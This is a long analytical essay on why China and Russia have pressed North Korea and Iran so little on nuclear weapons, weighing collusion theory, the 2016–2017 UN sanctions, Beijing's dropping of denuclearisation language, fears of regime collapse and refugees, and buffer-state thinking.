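Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman instead ask why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Their 2015 article, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, uses a game-theoretic model, which describes mathematically how each state's best choice depends on what others do. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017) collects reviews of the article by historians and political scientists.

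Coe and Vaynman argue that most states would give up the bomb if they could expect their rivals to do the same, so they comply voluntarily. A few want it regardless, and if they got it, others would follow. Someone has to coerce those few, which is feasible only because there aren't many of them. During the Cold War, neither superpower wanted to do this alone, because it would have carried the whole burden while its rival took advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore colluded, despite being enemies. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers became willing to take on the burden of enforcement after seeing how difficult newly nuclear allies could be, as France was within NATO and China was with Moscow.

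On this theory, China should restrain North Korea and Russia should help restrain Iran, as long as Washington restrains its own side. Russia's record up to 2022 fits the theory quite well. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, its diplomats still worked with Washington on the Iran deal. Dalton and colleagues credit them with help on the 300-kilogram limit on Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium and on the snapback procedure. But in March 2022, weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia demanded a written American guarantee that sanctions would not impede its trade and military cooperation with Iran. It has since stopped using its position as a nuclear supplier to press Tehran to admit inspectors.

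Whether that breakdown counts against Coe and Vaynman depends on why the superpowers colluded. Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who reviewed the article, doubts that difficult allies were the main cause. He thinks the Soviet Union's ability to strike the United States forced both sides to stabilise Europe, and that Moscow worried mainly about West Germany. On his account, cooperation on nonproliferation was part of a wider settlement between rivals and should weaken when that settlement does. Coe and Vaynman's account implies that a patron's dislike of disobedient nuclear clients should survive a quarrel with Washington. Nuti's explanation seems to fit North Korea better, since it has been a very disobedient client and yet China has become quieter about its weapons.

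Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, noted that the model was built for two superpowers and asked whether China would want to collude with Washington as the Soviet Union had. China's abstention in March 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea, is a discouraging sign. Jeffrey Feltman, a former senior UN official, took it to mean that China put its relations with Russia ahead of its nonproliferation concerns.

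The United States has made similar exceptions. When Washington wanted Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, defence secretary Harold Brown said it still objected to the Pakistani nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Maddux and Macdonald cite the remark as evidence that other interests could override American nonproliferation policy. Such episodes show that a government may want to stop a bomb but give that goal little weight when it needs the country building one.

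Neither theory deals directly with regime collapse. West Germany could forgo nuclear weapons and remain under American protection, whereas coercing North Korea might bring down its government. Coe and Vaynman's model includes the burden of enforcement, which China's fear of collapse would make unusually heavy. Even if China wanted to collude, it might decide that the burden was too great in this case.

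### What the Council cut in 2016 and 2017

The six North Korea resolutions of 2016 and 2017 are the strongest evidence against the view that China always puts stability first. For example, according to UN News' *UN Security Council toughens sanctions on DPR Korea over ballistic missile launches*, Resolution 2371 of August 2017 banned North Korean exports of coal, iron and iron ore, which earlier rules had allowed in limited amounts to support people's livelihoods. The drafters meant the export bans to cost Pyongyang $1 billion a year, the Kyiv Post reported.

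Resolution 2397, adopted in December, went furthest. The table combines the United Nations summary of the resolution's terms with the 2016 refined oil figure from London Korean Links' *UN Security Council Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017).

| What North Korea bought or sold | Before August 2017 | After December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal, iron and iron ore for export | Limited amounts | Banned |
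| Food, machinery, electrical equipment, stone, wood and ships for export | Mostly allowed | Banned |
| Imported industrial machinery, vehicles, iron and steel | Mostly allowed | Banned |
| Labour of its workers abroad | Allowed | All workers to go home within 24 months |
| Imported refined oil, such as petrol and diesel | 4.5 million barrels in 2016 | At most 500,000 barrels a year |
| Imported crude oil | About 4 million barrels a year | At most 4 million barrels a year |

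The limit on refined oil fell to 2 million barrels in September and then to 500,000, a total cut of 89%. The December limit on crude oil matched what North Korea was already receiving, according to CGTN's *UN adopts resolution to tighten sanctions against DPRK* (2017), from Chinese state television. The crude and refined limits add up to about 4.5 million barrels a year, down 47% from 8.5 million.

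North Korea gets nearly all of its crude from China and can refine it into petrol and diesel itself. So the Council left in place a source of fuel for the army and the economy that China could have cut off. The resolution also exempted a rail and port project through which Russia exports its own coal.

Even so, these were serious measures. If China had refused to take any added risk with the regime's survival, it must have believed that the regime could safely lose most of its export income and most of its imported petrol. That is hard to believe, though China may have expected smuggling to reduce the damage. The cuts fit better with a weighted ranking, in which China accepted considerable economic damage but withheld the measure most likely to bring the country to a halt.

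### Whether fear of an American attack explains the votes

Another possible explanation for China's consent to harsh sanctions is that it feared the United States would otherwise attack. A patron that cares only about the client's survival could reason this way. In the worked example, the patron with C = 1,000 would move from mild to heavy pressure if mild pressure carried an extra 2.4% chance of an American attack that toppled the regime and heavy pressure removed it.

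In 2017 American officials suggested that the United States might go beyond sanctions. On the day in June that the Security Council blacklisted 14 North Korean officials and four organisations, the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, said her country was ready to act "through other means, if necessary", according to BusinessLIVE's *UN slaps sanctions on North Koreans amid US warning* (2017). In September Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States might have to "totally destroy" North Korea. He said he hoped this would be unnecessary and that avoiding it was the UN's job, adding, "Let's see how they do."

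Chinese officials do seem to have been worried. Feltman led a UN delegation to Pyongyang that December, and China briefed him more extensively than any other government did. He says Chinese officials were alarmed by North Korea's sixth nuclear test and its launch of an intercontinental missile, and he cites this as an example of Beijing's alarm at moves that could bring an American military response.

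But the dates don't fit neatly. *UN Sanctions Against North Korea, 2017* (Musgrave 2017) sets American and North Korean statements beside the resolutions. Trump made his "fire and fury" threat three days after the August resolution and gave his speech eight days after the September one, so Haley's warning is better evidence for those two votes. More importantly, the Council passed both of the 2016 resolutions, which had already limited North Korean coal, while Barack Obama was still president. Fear of Trump therefore can't explain why China first agreed to sanctions on ordinary trade.

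Each of the larger resolutions also followed a nuclear test or a long-range missile launch, which is a simpler explanation for its timing. Fear of war probably explains part of why China went as far as it did in 2017, especially in agreeing to the second cut in refined oil. The 2016 votes are better evidence that China disliked the weapons themselves.

The Iran resolutions that both countries voted for between 2006 and 2010 were less demanding, because they left Iran free to sell its oil. Russia supported the resolutions but worked to dilute them. Dalton and colleagues describe this as a dual strategy, in which Russia kept Iran's favour by weakening the sanctions and used its cooperation to extract concessions from the West on other matters. Because Russia could trade its votes for concessions, those votes are weak evidence that it wanted nonproliferation.

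Russia's conduct over Bushehr, the nuclear power station it was building in Iran, is slightly stronger evidence. Russia deliberately delayed construction and fuel deliveries when Iran was defying international demands to stop its illicit nuclear work. This slowed a prized project without endangering Iran's government. The delays suggest that Moscow wanted to restrain the nuclear programme at that time, although they also gave Russia something to bargain with on both sides.

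### How the stated aim disappeared

China's old "three nos" formula put nuclear weapons last, but Xi Jinping moved denuclearisation to the front in 2013. The order changed back in October 2015, when Liu Yunshan, then China's fifth-ranking official, went to Pyongyang for the ruling party's anniversary and spoke of peace and stability before touching briefly on denuclearisation. Sun Xingjie, a Chinese professor cited in Chen's *China shifts focus in North Korea to regional stability*, said that Liu had reversed Beijing's official line. A month earlier, Xi had still put denuclearisation first in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*.

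The new word order in the Pyongyang speech was a poor guide to China's policy. North Korea tested another bomb in January 2016, and in March, within half a year of the speech, China voted for the first of the six resolutions. The word order apparently had more to do with the audience than with what Beijing would do next.

The later change goes beyond word order. Xi and Kim met five times in 2018 and 2019, and the official summaries of those meetings mentioned denuclearisation. According to AP, Chinese media quoted Xi as promising during his 2019 visit to Pyongyang to play a constructive part in denuclearisation. WKNO's *China re‑centers North Korea ties as nuclear silence reshapes balance* recounts that as late as 2023 China and Russia both backed a "dual track" of denuclearisation alongside a permanent peace settlement for Korea. By 2024 they had largely dropped it and were focusing on criticising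 American sanctions and military pressure.

Russia broke openly with the UN effort to denuclearise North Korea. In September 2023 foreign minister Sergei Lavrov dismissed the Security Council's resolutions on North Korea as the product of a different geopolitical climate. A year later he said North Korean denuclearisation was a "closed issue" for Moscow.

China has stopped mentioning North Korean denuclearization without any such announcement. The last official mention came in March 2024, when foreign minister Wang Yi reaffirmed the dual track, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China omits 'denuclearization' from newly-released defense white paper* (2025). The summary of Xi's meeting with Kim in September 2025 left it out. So did the white paper on arms control and nonproliferation that Beijing published on 27 November 2025, its first in 19 years. The white paper refers to an "impartial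 stance" and to resolving the Korean issue "through political means". Beijing almost certainly left out its standard position deliberately, since a policy document on nonproliferation is less likely than a speech to omit it by accident.

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the White House said the leaders had confirmed their shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. China said only that they had discussed the nuclear issue on the peninsula. Kim Yo-jong called the American version "false information". Beijing neither repeated nor publicly denied the White House's claim, so Washington could go on believing that China shared its goal without China having to affirm that to Pyongyang.

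In Pyongyang that June, Xi said nothing in public about the weapons. Days earlier, Kim had unveiled a new plant for nuclear material and promised to expand his arsenal "at an exponential rate". Asked about Xi's silence, a South Korean foreign ministry spokesman said that China still supported disarmament. His government had an interest in saying so, because its own policy depends on Chinese help.

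Kim made a state visit to Beijing in early December, and again the published accounts did not mention denuclearisation. Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Beijing drops denuclearization talk, Seoul’s nuclear-free vision slips further from reach* reported that experts now see the omission as the "new normal". Xi promised firm support for North Korea's "socialist cause" and called for more trade and new cross-border infrastructure. The Korea Times' *China must commit to NK denuclearization*, an editorial, asked Beijing to state plainly whether it was still committed to denuclearisation, but said it might be premature to conclude that China had accepted the North's arsenal.

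### Tacit acceptance or a changed sequence

In a 2020 study of Chinese thinking, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment described Beijing's hopes that Kim might trade his weapons away. He has since told the *South China Morning Post* that dropping the word "denuclearization" from official documents was "in effect, tacit acceptance of a nuclear-armed North Korea". According to *Korea JoongAng Daily*, he explained that Beijing had taken the nuclear issue off its agenda with Pyongyang after continued North Korean pressure. In June 2026 he said that China was playing down the weapons to improve relations.

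Zheng thinks China has only changed the order of the steps toward disarmament and has not accepted North Korea's arsenal. In his view, China would now welcome a freeze, limits on further activity, and monitoring without first demanding that Pyongyang renew its promise to disarm completely. His reasons are that the weapons have become part of the regime's legitimacy and development plans, and that insisting on their removal first would harden Pyongyang's resistance and strengthen the American alliances around China.

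Zheng and Zhao agree about most of what China is doing, but they differ over whether the goal of disarmament still affects its choices. Zheng says the government has lost faith in quick disarmament, while Zhao says it now wants something else more. In terms of the worked example, Zheng's account allows that China could dislike the weapons as much as ever but expect less from pressure.

Zheng writes that peaceful coexistence with a nuclear North Korea cannot be completely detached from the long-term principle of denuclearisation, but the white paper and the summit statements have detached the two, at least in public. If Beijing only wanted to postpone disarmament, it could have kept a sentence about the distant goal, as it did in 2019 while courting Kim. On the public record, Zhao's reading therefore seems more convincing than Zheng's.

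The evidence is incomplete, however, and China may still raise the subject in private. In the exchange with Feltman and colleagues, Patricia Kim of Brookings noted that Beijing continued to say its policy was unchanged, though she argued that its actions were inconsistent with this. According to the introduction to that exchange, neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be prioritising denuclearisation, although both were officially committed to it.

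Beijing may tacitly accept North Korea's nuclear weapons and still care about nonproliferation. Zhao himself warns that China's silence could push South Korea and Japan closer to Washington, one of the harms Zheng lists. If Beijing is knowingly taking that risk, it must either expect to gain more from better relations with Kim or doubt that speaking up would achieve anything. A serious Chinese attempt to get a freeze with inspectors would be good evidence for Zheng's view, but Xi's two summits with Kim in 2026 produced no public sign of one.

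### The case that American hostility is the root cause

Beijing and Moscow say they don't press harder because American threats are to blame for both nuclear programmes, so it is mainly up to Washington to fix the problem. China's calls to denuclearise the peninsula also cover American nuclear protection of South Korea and visits by American nuclear forces. Zheng therefore calls for "balanced security" and says that China worries less about American power than about how unpredictably Washington uses it.

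Russia makes a similar argument about particular decisions. When Trump and Kim failed to reach a deal in Hanoi in 2019, Russia blamed the United States for refusing to exchange sanctions relief for partial nuclear concessions. It condemned the American withdrawal from the Iran deal in 2018, and it now says that Western alarm about Iran's programme is a pretext for weakening the country. Russian officials also complain of double standards, because the United States obtained an exception to nuclear trade rules for India, which is outside the NPT, and is helping Australia acquire submarines that run on highly enriched uranium. Dalton and colleagues think Russia uses this argument to win support abroad, but they say it has some basis.

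The argument is strongest in Iran's case, since the United States abandoned the 2015 deal and later bombed Iranian nuclear sites in two wars. This history gives Iranian leaders evidence that agreements offer no protection.

A government could blame Washington for these weapons programmes and still want the weapons gone. Blaming Washington implies that it should make the first concession, but doesn't determine how much a North Korean or Iranian bomb would harm China or Russia, or excuse them from steps they could take themselves. American hostility did not oblige Russia to buy North Korean missiles in breach of resolutions it had voted for. Better security guarantees also don't seem to have reduced North Korea's desire for weapons. It has had defence promises from both China and Russia since 2024 and is still expanding its arsenal, perhaps because Kim doubts that either would fight for him.

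## Fear of collapse: refugees, loose weapons and disorder at the border

The usual explanation for China's restraint is that it fears what would come over the border if North Korea's regime collapsed. Regime collapse means that the ruling group loses control and no orderly successor takes over. The succession after Kim Jong Il died in December 2011 was orderly, since his son took over and the government carried on. If a foreign army removed the government, that would be regime change from outside, although a collapse might follow. A war could drive people into China even if the government survived it.

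Saeed and Przystup (2011), in *Korean Futures*, a study for the US National Defense University, use the term more broadly. They count any end to the Kim family's rule as regime collapse, even an orderly replacement by other members of the elite, and distinguish it from state collapse, in which North Korea itself ceases to exist. They thought even regime collapse was a remote possibility, and expected China to respond by assembling a new government from the existing elite. Draudt (2013), in *Outward Migration Flows in the Event of Regime Collapse*, interviewed the South Korean researcher Go Myong-hyun, who thought things would probably return to normal within weeks of a coup or an assassination. If these forecasts are right, the Kims could fall without much harm reaching China, and the dangerous case is one in which nobody gains control.

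### How many people might leave

The best-known forecast, of 3 million refugees, comes from the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank. Bruce Bennett of RAND, an American research institute, repeated it in talking points for a conference in Seoul (Bennett 2013). *Refugees, Internal Displacement, and the Future of the Korean Peninsula*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces several such forecasts to their origins and finds little basis for them.

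| Forecaster | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Korea, 2007 | 3 million, mostly to South Korea | One in four household members decides to flee |
| South Korean planners, as cited by Stares and Wit, 2009 | Up to 1 million, with more than 500,000 going to China and up to 300,000 to South Korea | No account of the cause, timing or routes |
| Bennett, 2013 | 3 million to South Korea and even more trying to enter China | The Bank of Korea's figure, with little explanation of the Chinese one |
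| Go, 2013 | Well under 4 million to China | The further people live from the border, the fewer leave |
| CSIS | Much smaller and slower flows to China than others predict | Comparison with Syria, and walking distances |

Go took his population figures from LandScan, a database that estimates how many people live in each square kilometre from satellite images and settlement patterns. He then assumed that the share of people who leave falls in a straight line with distance from the border, and that those south of Pyongyang stay at home or move within the country. He reasoned that most people risk more by leaving home than by staying, unless the killing is close by. He did not derive the straight line from a real exodus. The 4 million is his count of the people living in the strip of North Korea that China might occupy to keep refugees out. He concluded that such a buffer zone would probably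 leave China responsible for more people than it kept away.

The CSIS estimate relies on the Syrian civil war. The UN refugee agency recorded no Syrian refugees until nine months into the fighting, and its count took nearly two years to reach 500,000. Syrians had cars, mobile phones and at least 34 border crossings. North Koreans would mostly have to walk, and the walk to a main crossing from the provinces away from the border would take 24 to 195 hours. Many more people would therefore flee within the country than leave it.

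The comparison with Syria is better evidence that refugees would leave slowly at first than that their total number would be small, because Syria eventually produced 4.9 million refugees. It also fits North Korea's far north less well. About 7.1 million North Koreans live in the provinces along the Chinese border, some within three hours' walk of a crossing. If only 7% of them left for China, it would receive the 500,000 refugees that the South Korean planners expected.

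### Disease, deserters and weapons

Many of these people would probably head for Yanbian, a poor prefecture of Jilin province. About 38% of its population was ethnically Korean when Thompson and Freeman studied it in *Flood Across the Border* (2009). The Tumen river, which separates Yanbian from North Korea, is less than 12 metres wide in places and freezes for months. Some South Korean nationalists claim the area as Korean land, which makes Beijing more sensitive about who settles there. *Preventing a Post Collapse Crisis in North Korea* lists crime, radicalisation in the camps and unrest among ethnic Koreans as China's likely worries. Saeed and Przystup add tuberculosis, which was more common in North Korea than anywhere outside sub-Saharan Africa and was often drug-resistant.

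Some of the people crossing the border might be armed. Thompson and Freeman report that North Korean soldiers, alone or in small groups, were already raiding Chinese border villages in the 2000s. In a collapse, whole units could desert with their weapons, and China would have no North Korean commander to complain to.

The bigger danger is that someone loses, sells or fires the nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Aum (2017), in *North Korea and the Need for a US-ROK-PRC Dialogue*, calls this the most important concern in a collapse, especially for the United States. Brookings' *North Korea Collapse Scenarios* points out that outsiders and most insiders have little idea where the nuclear material is. Go says most of the material for these weapons is north of Pyongyang, where Chinese troops could arrive sooner than American or South Korean ones. Bennett expects each side to fear that the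 other will get there first. In The World's *North Korea collapse inevitable, new report says* (2016), he says American interest in the sites could force China to seize them. Bennett and Lind (2011) list a war between China and the United States among the possible results of a collapse. They estimated that stabilising the country could take 200,000 to 400,000 troops, according to 38 North's *The Security Challenges of North Korean Collapse* (2011).

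Each new warhead makes a collapse more dangerous. North Korea probably had enough plutonium for a handful of bombs in 2006, and it now has about 60 warheads. A patron that avoids pressuring its client for fear of loose weapons therefore has more reason to hold back every year. The same fear was a good reason to press hard in 2006, when there was much less to secure.

### The famine of the 1990s

North Korea has already had one disaster on the scale that people fear. In the mid and late 1990s its food distribution system failed, and the famine that followed killed millions by some estimates. Growing numbers of hungry people crossed into China, but nobody knows how many. Thompson and Freeman found that many people put the number living there in the following decade at 200,000 to 300,000, while others put it at 30,000 to 50,000. The estimates may differ partly because some people crossed repeatedly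 to fetch food and then went home.

At first, border enforcement was fairly lenient. Ethnic Koreans in Yanbian took people in, often to repay North Koreans who had helped their families during China's Cultural Revolution, and local North Korean officials often ignored the crossings. Beijing kept sending food and energy to North Korea. As more people tried to stay, both governments cracked down. China returned those it caught, and they faced harsh punishment and sometimes execution. China still treats North Koreans who cross as illegal migrants. But a border agreement reportedly signed in 1998 exempts people who cross because of natural disasters or other circumstances beyond their control, so officials had apparently considered the possibility of a mass influx.

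The North Korean state survived the famine. Courtland Robinson, who studied the famine migration, judged in *North Korea Migration Patterns and Prospects* that migration alone was unlikely to bring down the regime. Migration may even have helped the regime survive, since access to China seems to have eased hunger in the northeast.

Kang Chol-hwan, a defector who runs an NGO in Seoul, disagrees. He told The Korea Times (2023) that if North Koreans learned that China was safe, the exodus would be unstoppable, border guards would be among the first to leave, and Kim Jong Un's rule would begin to end. On this view, China deports people to protect the regime as well as to keep refugees out. Many people crossed during the famine without setting off the collapse he predicts, which counts against his claim. But China never promised that anyone could stay, so the famine did not test that case.

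### The China Mobile document

In December 2017 a document apparently from China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, appeared on Chinese social media. It described plans for refugee sites in Jilin and the company's work to supply them with communications. Nobody has publicly authenticated it, and press accounts of it conflict.

All the accounts give five planned sites, but they differ on the locations. Business Insider quotes the document as saying the Changbai county government "plans to set up five refugee sites in Changbai". NDTV, citing the *Guardian*, also puts all five in the county, but says the document names only three. TIME, citing the *New York Times*, puts three in villages in Changbai and the other two in two other cities in Jilin. So at least three sites were probably in Changbai, and the location of the other two is unclear.

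The dates don't match either. Global Security Review's *China Constructing Refugee Camps Along North Korean Border* says a company manager inspected a site on 2 December, but Defense One's *China May Be Preparing Refugee Sites in Case of a Korean War*, relaying Radio Free Asia, dates the document 7 July. A July document couldn't describe a December visit, so either one of the dates is wrong or there was more than one document.

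When asked about the camps, foreign ministry spokesman Lu Kang said "I haven't seen such reports" and neither confirmed nor denied that China was building them. Company and local officials told Radio Free Asia that the work was not for refugee camps. A few days later, a China Mobile spokesman apparently told a British newspaper that the government had ordered the sites and that "no one is panicking".

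The document seems to be better evidence that China fears war than that it fears a North Korean collapse, though people often cite it as proof of the latter. It appeared days after North Korea tested an intercontinental missile, and Zhang Liangui, a professor at the Communist Party's school for officials, said then that a conflict between North Korea and the United States was "highly possible". Fortune's *China Is Preparing for War Between the U.S. and North Korea* (2017) reports that the *New York Times* saw the sites as a sign of real fear of such a war.

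A careful government would also prepare camps even if it was not afraid. Cheng Xiaohe, a North Korea specialist at Renmin University in Beijing, said it would be irresponsible not to prepare. According to Business Insider, the camps had room for thousands of people, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands in the forecasts. Later that month, China voted for the harshest sanctions it has ever accepted on North Korea. If Beijing thought those sanctions might bring down the regime, the camps could have made that risk easier to accept, which would make them a sign of readiness more than fear.

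### Whether China could hold the border

China has far more control over the border than it did in the 1990s. According to a Reuters investigation carried by The Standard, China has added deportation centres, hundreds of facial-recognition cameras and extra boat patrols along the 1,400-kilometre border.

The International Crisis Group attributes the limited number of crossings partly to Pyongyang's controls on movement inside the country, and expects those limits to last unless the economy collapses completely. In a collapse, China would lose both the North Korean guards and the government to which it returns the people it catches. Bob Collins, a former US defence analyst, told Quartz (*It's time to start considering what a North Korean refugee crisis would look like*) that feeding and sheltering the troops needed to block the border would be a huge challenge, and that a buffer zone inside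 North Korea would be harder still. China probably could not stop everyone, though it would have time to prepare if the exodus began slowly, as Syria's did.

China has also absorbed a similar influx before, when it took in nearly 300,000 refugees from Vietnam, mostly in the late 1970s and 1980s, when it was much poorer. About 220,000 arrived in Guangxi, where officials put them in homes, warehouses, schools and tents before moving many to state farms. Resettlement took nearly a decade. Most of those refugees were ethnic Chinese and many spoke a Chinese dialect, so North Koreans would be harder to settle. Still, half a million refugees over a year or two would be a serious regional problem but not much of a threat to China as a whole. Fear of refugees alone therefore seems too weak to justify two decades of restraint, and loose weapons and a possible clash with American troops are better reasons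 for it.

### Whether sanctions could cause a collapse

China needs to fear a collapse only if its own pressure could plausibly cause one. *The United States and its allies need to understand China's North Korea policy* (Mibae, 2018) puts a refugee crisis caused by excessive sanctions or American military action first among Beijing's concerns. Mibae was a Japanese diplomat, and much of the evidence about this fear comes from foreigners describing what they think Beijing believes.

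North Korea's record suggests that economic hardship alone is unlikely to topple the government. It survived the famine and the loss of most of its legal exports in 2017. In 2020 it closed its border against Covid-19, which stopped most of its recorded trade with China, and kept the border largely shut until 2023.

None of this shows what a complete Chinese cut-off would do. During the famine, China and South Korea sent aid, which Go thinks was meant to keep the regime stable. During the pandemic, Kim could have reopened the border whenever he judged the damage too great. He could not end a long halt to crude oil himself, and it would affect the army. China can therefore reasonably consider an oil halt too risky, but that reasoning does not apply to lesser measures, such as arresting smugglers or closing front companies.

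Fear of collapse also does not explain well why China has applied less pressure on North Korea since 2018. In the exchange with Feltman and colleagues, Andrew Yeo of Brookings said that regime stability was still a top priority for Beijing even though Kim's rule appeared "more stable than ever". If fear of collapse were the main thing holding China back, China should have become more willing to apply pressure as collapse became less likely. North Korea's growing arsenal may explain part of the decline in pressure, since a collapse would now do more damage. But competition with Russia for influence over Kim is probably a better explanation.

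### The other patrons and clients

Russia has much less to fear from North Korean refugees than China does. Its border with North Korea is only 17 kilometres long. The South Korean planners' figures imply that roughly 200,000 refugees would go to Russia and Japan combined, and CSIS left Russia out of its estimate. Even if Russia expected a large share of those refugees, that would not explain why it now buys North Korean weapons and vetoes UN monitoring. Russia would worry more about loose warheads near Vladivostok than about refugees.

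Neither China nor Russia has a land border with Iran. If the Iranian government fell, most refugees would reach Turkey, Iraq, Pakistan and other neighbours first. Russia might then worry about disorder in the Caucasus, and China about disorder in Pakistan, but these harms would be indirect. Iran's missing enriched uranium would be a real danger in a collapse, but at least as much to Israel, the United States and the Gulf states as to Russia or China.

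Fear of collapse doesn't explain the whole pattern. On its own, it should have made China more willing to sanction Iran than North Korea, but China accepted much harsher UN sanctions on North Korea, perhaps because of the nuclear tests. The tests, however, can't explain why China and Russia protected Iran in 2025 and 2026, when they had little to fear from refugees.

### A weak client's bargaining power

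A client can exploit its patron's fear that it will collapse. Suppose China threatens to cut off North Korea's oil unless Kim ends missile tests. If he refuses, China must either back down or impose a cut-off that might bring down his government. Kim can see this, so he has reason to doubt the threat. The closer his government seems to collapse, the riskier the cut-off becomes for China. His weakness protects him best against extreme pressure of this kind and does little to protect him from a ban on luxury goods, which China could enforce without endangering him.

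This power has limits, because Kim would lose far more from a collapse than China would. If he believed that China would cut off the oil, he would have strong reason to give way first. The outcome depends partly on which of them looks more willing to risk a collapse.

North Korea could also use refugees as a threat without risking its own collapse. Thompson and Freeman call this a "Mariel outpouring", after the port from which Cuba let more than 100,000 people leave for Florida in 1980. Pyongyang might send, or threaten to send, prisoners, the sick and the elderly across the border, and ask China for aid in return for stopping. No case of this is known, although some suspect local officials let hungry people cross in the 1990s.

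Jeffrey Feltman suggests another reason patrons may avoid pressing a client, which is that they fear being seen to fail. This fear can restrain a patron even when the client is in no danger of collapse. He thinks Moscow may have held back for this reason in Syria, where Russian diplomats defended the government in public but privately voiced concern about the starvation of opposition areas.

All this makes it tempting for a patron to exaggerate the danger, because fear of causing a collapse is a more respectable excuse for not pushing harder than unwillingness. China's secrecy adds to the suspicion that it is exaggerating. Beijing treats planning for a North Korean crisis as a state secret, and Thompson and Freeman found it unwilling to discuss the subject even privately with South Korea, the United States or Japan. A government mainly worried about refugees and loose warheads should want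 such talks, since they would make a collapse less dangerous. But Pyongyang would be furious to learn of them, so China may be keeping silent for fear of offending its client.

The largest refugee figures came from South Korea's central bank and an American analyst who wanted governments to prepare, not from Beijing. Hyeon Seoung Il, a critic of the collapse forecasts, warned in 2013 that South Korea should not base its policy on the North's security out of fear of an exodus. *Discard NK Refugee Exodus Concerns* (2013), a blog reply, says that people who plan for a collapse are not arguing for such a policy. Hyeon's warning applies more strongly to China, which has spent heavily on guarding the border but has apparently done little with other governments to make a collapse safer.

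## Buffers and the fear that a client will change sides

An orderly change of government in Pyongyang or Tehran would send few refugees across any border, but China or Russia could still lose a buffer. A buffer is a state that a government values because it keeps a rival's forces or influence away. A buffer of territory provides distance from hostile troops. North Korea, for example, puts a few hundred kilometres between China and the American forces in South Korea. A buffer of alignment is a government that won't join the rival, wherever it is.

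A patron can have a buffer without an allied government, and vice versa. The treaty that allowed Germany to unify in 1990 let the whole country belong to NATO but barred foreign troops from the former East Germany, so Moscow lost an ally but kept some of its buffer. Iran is closer to the opposite case. It borders neither Russia nor China, so if it changed sides, they would mostly lose a government that opposes Washington.

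Neither kind of buffer strictly requires the present rulers to stay in power. A general who overthrew Kim Jong Un could keep American troops out just as well. The buffer argument therefore explains why a patron would want the regime to survive only if the patron thinks a change of ruler would probably lead to unification with the South or a turn towards Washington.

### A unified Korea with American troops

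The Asan Forum's *Limits of Chinese Patience Toward North Korea* (2017) describes three outcomes that Beijing wants to avoid: a unified Korea under American leadership, a North Korean collapse, and a North Korean nuclear arsenal. On this account, China has traditionally seen the arsenal as the least bad, because China would certainly lose from the other two. Beijing fears a collapse partly because South Korean and American troops might move in and unify the country.

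China is open to Korean unification on some terms. It wants all the powers concerned, itself included, to agree to it, and it wants the new country to have no nuclear weapons and to be neutral between Beijing and Washington. Neutrality looks unattainable for now because Washington is unlikely to end its alliance with South Korea in exchange for unification. Beijing also expects that the United States would use Korea as a base in a war over Taiwan. It therefore prefers to postpone unification. Some of its worries don't involve the United States. In 1973 the East German embassy in Pyongyang reported a Chinese fear that a unified Korea would become more independent and produce a leader with ambitions beyond the peninsula.

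The Korean War is usually given as the reason Beijing cares so much about keeping North Korea as a buffer. In October 1950 American-led forces crossed the 38th parallel, the old dividing line between the two Koreas, and advanced towards the Yalu river on the Chinese border. China's army drove them back, losing nearly 200,000 soldiers by its official count. Shen Zhihua, China's best-known historian of the war, thinks Mao wanted to protect his new government, but also to win Stalin's trust and live up to his role as leader of revolution in Asia. In *脆弱的聯盟* (2024), a history of relations between Beijing, Moscow and Pyongyang, he writes that Mao repeatedly asked to send disguised Chinese troops well before the Americans came near the Yalu, and that Stalin refused until the North Korean army was falling apart.

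China's view of American troops in Korea has also depended on its relations with Washington. When the two governments were drawing together against the Soviet Union in 1971 and 1972, they agreed, by Shen's account, that keeping the troops in South Korea for the time being helped stabilize the peninsula. Fei-Ling Wang (2018), in *China and the Prospects of Denuclearization of North Korea*, thinks Beijing might even accept a unified Korea run from Seoul if it were certain that the new country would side with it against the United States, which he calls "a big if". If he and Shen are right, China cares more about political alignment than about the physical distance a buffer provides.

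Wang goes further and argues that hostility to American power helps the Communist Party stay in power but damages China's national interest, which friendly relations would serve better. This is hard to test, because almost any Chinese policy towards Washington can serve the Party in some way. His claim about alignment doesn't depend on this argument.

### The Chinese debate over abandoning North Korea

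On 27 February 2013, two weeks after North Korea's third nuclear test, the *Financial Times* published an article by Deng Yuwen called "China should abandon North Korea". Deng was deputy editor of *Study Times*, the journal of the school that trains rising Party officials. Several Chinese publications had turned the article down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *North Korea, China's problem child* (2013).

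Deng wanted Beijing to give up on the Kims and press for Korean unification. Sino-NK's *Over the Line* (2015) counts five arguments in his case. He thought it dangerous to base an alliance on shared ideology, and he no longer believed that North Korea was worth having as a strategic ally. Daily NK reported that he also considered Pyongyang unwilling or unable to reform and thought it was already pulling away from Beijing. Finally, he argued that North Korea might one day use its nuclear weapons to blackmail China.

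The government responded by punishing Deng. The Committee to Protect Journalists' statement *Chinese editor suspended for op-ed on North Korea ties* (2013) reports that the foreign ministry complained and that Deng told a South Korean newspaper he had lost his post. Lee Seong-hyon, who interviewed Deng, noted in The Korea Times that many foreigners had assumed from Deng's job that he was speaking for the Party. Lee's *Why Did We Get China Wrong?* traces how this helped create a popular expectation that China would drop North Korea. Beijing made clear after the nuclear test of January 2016 that it would not.

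Shen made a more detailed case in a lecture in Dalian on 19 March 2017. He called North Korea "China's latent enemy" and said that South Korea could be a friend. He argued that China needs quiet borders to develop, but that the peninsula will stay tense while it is divided because each Korea wants unification on its own terms. North Korean tests give the United States a reason to bring in more forces. According to *Shen Zhihua*, China Policy's summary of the lecture, he also thought Beijing should support peaceful unification. He expected the refugees to be manageable and the trade to greatly help China's struggling northeast.

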